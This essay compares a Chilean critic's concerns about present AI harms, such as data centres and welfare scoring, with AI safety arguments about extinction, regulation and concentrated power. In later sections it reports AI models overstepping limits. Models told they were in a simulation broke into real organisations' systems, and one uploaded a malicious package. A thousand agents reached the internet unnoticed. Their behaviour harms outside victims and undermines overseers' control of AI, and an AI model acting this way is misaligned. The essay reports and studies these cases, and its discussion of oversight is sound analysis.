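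Leading technology companies in Chile also promised to run their data centres entirely on renewable energy by 2025. Chile's strong sunshine makes this more plausible there than in most countries, but companies often keep such promises by buying as much clean power over a year as they use, while their servers run at night on whatever the grid supplies. The cross-border investigation found that claims about renewable energy concealed new fossil-fuel plants in the region. Clean power would also not reduce the data centres' noise or remove the diesel stored there.

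### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms also comes from the global South. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the North use the idea of existential risk to attract investment while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering", but it adds that nobody should dismiss such risks entirely.

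Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain). Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that all the texts would be written in the same way. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

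The headlines about catastrophe made readers more inclined to think AI could cause one. In the first experiment, the average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Readers in that experiment also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points, although this effect was weaker in the third experiment. If attention were a fixed quantity, concern about present harms should have fallen. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

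One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

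The finding is narrower than the paper's title. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by a commentator sympathetic to AI safety, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. A person can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited space and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, and concludes that the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Peña's complaint about technology journalists is also left open, because it concerns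 what editors choose to cover, and so is the effect on the agenda of an AI summit. The joint declaration her institute published shows that civil society groups tried to influence the Paris summit, but not how much time the governments there gave to water or labour.

The participants were also all American or British. A resident of Cerrillos may react differently to a headline about extinction, especially if it appears instead of a story about the nearby data centre. The present dangers Hoes and Gilardi discuss are mainly bias, misinformation and lost jobs, not the harms Peña cares about most.

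Critics have not supplied much evidence that talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions each one. Talk of extinction did grow at the same time as investment in AI, but ChatGPT could have caused both. Even if the talk did increase investment, that would not prove that anyone neglected present harms as a result. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves could draw attention away from present harms. There are also counterexamples, such as a committee of the British House of Lords that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

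### Useful stories can be true

People in this debate often treat three claims as one: that stories about extinction help AI companies, that they draw attention away from other harms, and that they are false. A company's marketing plans could prove the first, and records of what governments funded and newspapers printed could prove the second. Neither kind of evidence would show whether the stories are false. Burglar alarm companies profit from fear of burglary, but we would still need crime figures to know how common burglary is.

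Peña's comments support the first claim and, less firmly, the second. She did not make the third, and her book shows why it would not follow. According to Cornejo Silva, Peña accepts in the book that human activity is driving the Earth towards a sixth mass extinction, but she objects to the funereal way people talk about the climate, as if ordinary people could do nothing. For Peña, then, a catastrophe can be real even when talk of it makes people passive and gives billionaires a chance to pose as rescuers.

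Likewise, to show that extinction from AI is impossible or very unlikely, a critic would need evidence about the systems themselves, such as what they can do and whether their developers can control them. Even if the danger is real, the companies that warn of it may be using it to sell their products, and the people of Cerrillos still have a good case for an environmental assessment.

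## Where does Peña's view meet AI safety, and where do they part?

Peña and AI safety researchers do not seem to have debated each other at any length. Comparing them therefore relies on texts written for other purposes, and an outside reader, rather than Peña, makes most of the links between those texts. AI safety also has no single position. The people who fear losing control of AI include politicians, campaigners and employees of AI companies, and they disagree about what to do.

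### Should anyone build it?

Varon and Peña ask whether a welfare system should exist at all. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar asked the same question about the most powerful AI and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Under their proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system is superintelligent if it can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

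The bill would also ban AI systems that show some warning signs, including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release.

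Several people who work at AI companies supported the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, and some safety groups have doubts about it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

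Sanders and Casar judge a system by what it can do, while Varon and Peña first ask who wants it and why. The bill would not cover the Salta pregnancy platform, because the platform lacks the capability to overthrow anyone. Varon and Peña's questions apply to both kinds of system, since we can ask who profits from a superintelligence or from a welfare score. A capability limit would be easier for a regulator to enforce, although the bill's limit is so broad that some of today's models may already exceed it.

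The two sides are closer on the burden of proof. *Fostering a Federated AI Commons ecosystem*, a policy paper for the G20 by Varon, Costanza-Chock and Gebru, calls for companies to prove that their products are harmless before releasing them. Peña did not co-write the paper, but it reproduces the framework she developed with Varon. The paper would count damage to human rights and the environment as harm, whereas Sanders and Casar are mainly concerned with dangerous capabilities. Both would make companies wait for permission to release a product.

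An earlier bill went further towards joining the two agendas. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres until the United States had several safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sanders's Senate office, says that AI would have to be safe, workers would have to share in its profits, and data centres could not raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. The bill would also ban exports of American AI computing equipment to countries without such safeguards. If Chile failed to qualify, the ban might stop a data centre in Santiago more surely than an environmental court could. But Congress would make that decision, and the data centre's neighbours would again have no part in it.

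### Distrust of what companies say about themselves

Peña's complaint that apocalyptic talk works as marketing now has a counterpart within AI safety. The Center for AI Safety, which released the 2023 statement on extinction risk, led a public attack on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and racing to build AI that can improve itself. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than 81 billion dollars.

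More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They included Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone, Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's work on machine learning ethics, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. This looks like the alliance that Peña's work would suggest, but we can infer little about anyone's reasons from a signature, since Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, also signed.

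Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had already accused Anthropic of having a "veneer of safety", for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks the company's first safety policy paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its current products could do. Criminals have used Claude for fraud, and cybersecurity researchers say someone recently used it to steal data from the Mexican government. If Anthropic took Khlaaf's advice, it would spend more effort on ordinary errors and misuse, but many of the statement's signatories would still want it to stop racing towards superintelligence.

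The Center for AI Safety thinks that Anthropic exploits a true warning. Peña is suspicious of both Anthropic's use of the warning and the warning itself, although she has never called it false.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Varon and Peña doubted that Chilean caseworkers would often overrule a score from Sistema Alerta Niñez. They also argue, in Coding Rights' *Not My AI*, that human oversight can protect the software from criticism. When the developers considered whether the score might treat richer children unfairly, they advised frontline staff to assess wealthy families more attentively. If a caseworker then missed something, the mistake would look like the caseworker's, and the model could keep operating with what Varon and Peña call "some impunity".

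Safety researchers worry more about speed and scale. Bernie Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The office was promoting a bill and chose the most alarming quotations from those messages. The delay is still a problem for anyone who relies on human supervision, because OpenAI's engineers could not stop the activity until they noticed it.

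When Anthropic searched its records for similar cases in 2026, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. No team could read that many, so the company had Claude read them. That may be the only practical method, but the people involved relied on one AI system to report on the conduct of other AI systems, which gave them much less independence than the phrase "human oversight" suggests.

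The two problems need different remedies. Faster monitoring would not help a caseworker who is afraid to reject a score, and giving families a right of appeal would not help an engineer whose agents are already on the internet.

### Concentrated power

Peña told Mussa that her book was about how much power people are handing to a few large technology companies. She said the companies already knew what people did at work and in public, and that since the pandemic they have also entered homes and private lives. She called their power historic, even by the standards of world capitalism. Sanders used similar words when he announced his bill, saying that nobody should leave humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

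The first *International AI Safety Report*, which an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, included market concentration, the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research, and environmental damage among the risks of AI. It treated concentration largely as a practical problem, because if hospitals, banks and governments depend on the same few models, one flaw could disrupt them all at once. Peña would object even to a monopoly that never broke down, because of who profits from it and who has to accept its terms.

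*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, comes closer to Peña's view. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does those jobs, institutions could stop responding to people even if no machine rebels. A family that must accept a score to get a benefit has already lost some of its influence in this way. But Kulveit and colleagues think almost everyone could end up in that family's position, perhaps including the officials who designed the score.

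Safety measures can concentrate power. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked the French company Mistral last on safety. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral replied that the index penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt, and called "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" a risk in itself. Mistral's failing grade gives it a motive to criticise the index, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. If a safety law required a licence that only the richest companies could afford, Peña's "handful of actors" could end up with fewer competitors.

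Varon and colleagues prefer many small models, each built with a community for one job. They point to African organisations whose translation tools for languages such as Amharic and Twi did better than a Meta model that covered 200 languages. Many safety researchers would not object to small translation models. They worry about powerful general models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall one after discovering that it helps people make weapons. A licensing law could exempt the small models if legislators agreed on which ones qualify.

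Both sides also worry about military uses of AI. The institute's reviewers described the industry's turn to military work as an emerging present harm, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military use of their models. Varon and colleagues want the G20 to ban public funding for military AI.

### Does the danger come from owners or from the systems?

Safety researchers can agree with Peña that AI has an owner and still find her critique incomplete, because a system may do things its owner never wanted. Companies were reporting such cases by 2026, though in 2023 critics could call the concern speculation.

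Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth case. In all four, it had asked the models to practise hacking and told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them online. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

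In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though its assessment was critical. In another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a mistaken connection cannot explain that case.

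These incidents are safety researchers' best reply to the charge that they neglect present harm for an imaginary future. Unintended actions by AI now have real victims. Nobody died, and a reckless break-in during a test is far from human extinction, but critics who want to discuss only what AI is doing today now have to discuss such actions too.

Someone who shares Peña's approach could answer that the incidents were failures of company conduct. Anthropic chose to test hacking skills with its usual safeguards switched off. It relied on an outside partner, which had built all four tests, and it found the break-ins only when it went back through its records. The organisations its models broke into had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Varon and Peña make the same complaint about the Chilean state, which never consulted poor families about a system that would score them.

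Both explanations are true, and both are needed. No outsider would have been harmed if the test had been properly sealed, or if the models had stopped when they detected signs that the target was real. Ownership and competition help to explain why a company rushes such tests and who is harmed by a mistake. But researchers have to study the model itself to learn why, after being told to practise on a dummy target, it carried on against a real company even though this did not benefit the model's owner.

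### Particular communities or all of humanity

Varon and Peña write about specific people, such as girls in a poor district of Salta and families who need a benefit, while Sanders and Casar write about "humanity". Peña's reason for rejecting "Anthropocene" also applies to that word. If "humanity" faces a threat, readers can easily assume that humanity also decides how to meet it, when the people deciding may be a few executives and officials in California and Washington.

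Still, extinction would also kill the residents of Cerrillos, who have had no influence over how fast OpenAI or Google develops new models. This makes extinction a matter of justice in Peña's own sense, perhaps the most extreme case of people suffering from a decision others made for them. Lesser disasters would probably affect people more unequally. A wave of AI-assisted hacking would hurt a small public hospital with old computers more than a bank with its own security team.

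### Does technical repair help?

Varon and Peña complain that the developers of the Chilean score looked for ways to improve it but never questioned whether it was a valid tool. Much of the developers' advice was about persuasion. They wanted the ministry to approach families with "a positive formulation" and not dwell on risk factors, and wrote of "service acceptability", meaning whether families would go along with the programme. Varon and Peña conclude that better presentation protected the system from accountability.

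Safety researchers have reason to resist applying this conclusion to all technical work. An engineer who makes a model stop before it enters a stranger's network does not make an unjust programme look respectable. Researchers have found that safety training often works less well in languages that are rare in a model's training data, so speakers of Quechua or Guaraní may get less protection than speakers of English. Fixing this would help people the industry usually neglects.

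We can separate these cases by asking whether the people at risk would want the system if it worked perfectly. The owner of a hacked network would gain from a perfectly obedient model, but a mother who objects to the state scoring her children would gain little from a perfectly accurate score and might find it harder to fight.

### Certain harm and uncertain catastrophe

Varon and colleagues write that speculation about an apocalypse "in the far future" distracts people from real harm. But people who worry about AI mostly expect powerful systems soon. Ozy Brennan wrote *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* in reply to the philosopher Émile Torres. Torres and Timnit Gebru, one of Varon's co-authors on the G20 paper, coined "TESCREAL" as a label for a group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley. Brennan argues that the real dispute is about facts, since whether people worry more about AI or climate change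 depends on whether they think AI could kill everyone within 30 years.

Arithmetic supports Brennan up to a point. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which is more than almost any present harm. If the chance is one in a million, the figure falls to 8,000, and many present harms are worse. So people with the same values can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about that probability, which nobody can reliably measure.

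Peña would still object if both sides agreed on the number of expected deaths, because the total doesn't show who suffers a harm or who chose it. A government might accept a drought in one town in exchange for a small reduction in global risk. That could lower expected deaths overall and still give the town good reason to feel cheated. But Peña cannot reject concern about uncertain future harm in general, because her own climate work depends on taking it seriously. Brennan points out that most of the people climate change will hurt have not been born yet.

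Often the same policy can serve both Peña's goals and those of AI safety. Making companies report incidents would help both a hacked business and a community that wants to know what a data centre does, and pausing advanced AI would slow both the demand for new data centres and the race to superintelligence. Brennan also notes that large funders in effective altruism, a movement that supports much AI safety work, give both to causes that help people alive today and to work on the far future. The conflict is sharper for a government with few technical staff, because the same auditors could be needed to test a new model for hacking ability and to inspect the software that ranks poor families. Putting off either task would delay protection for the people it is meant to help.
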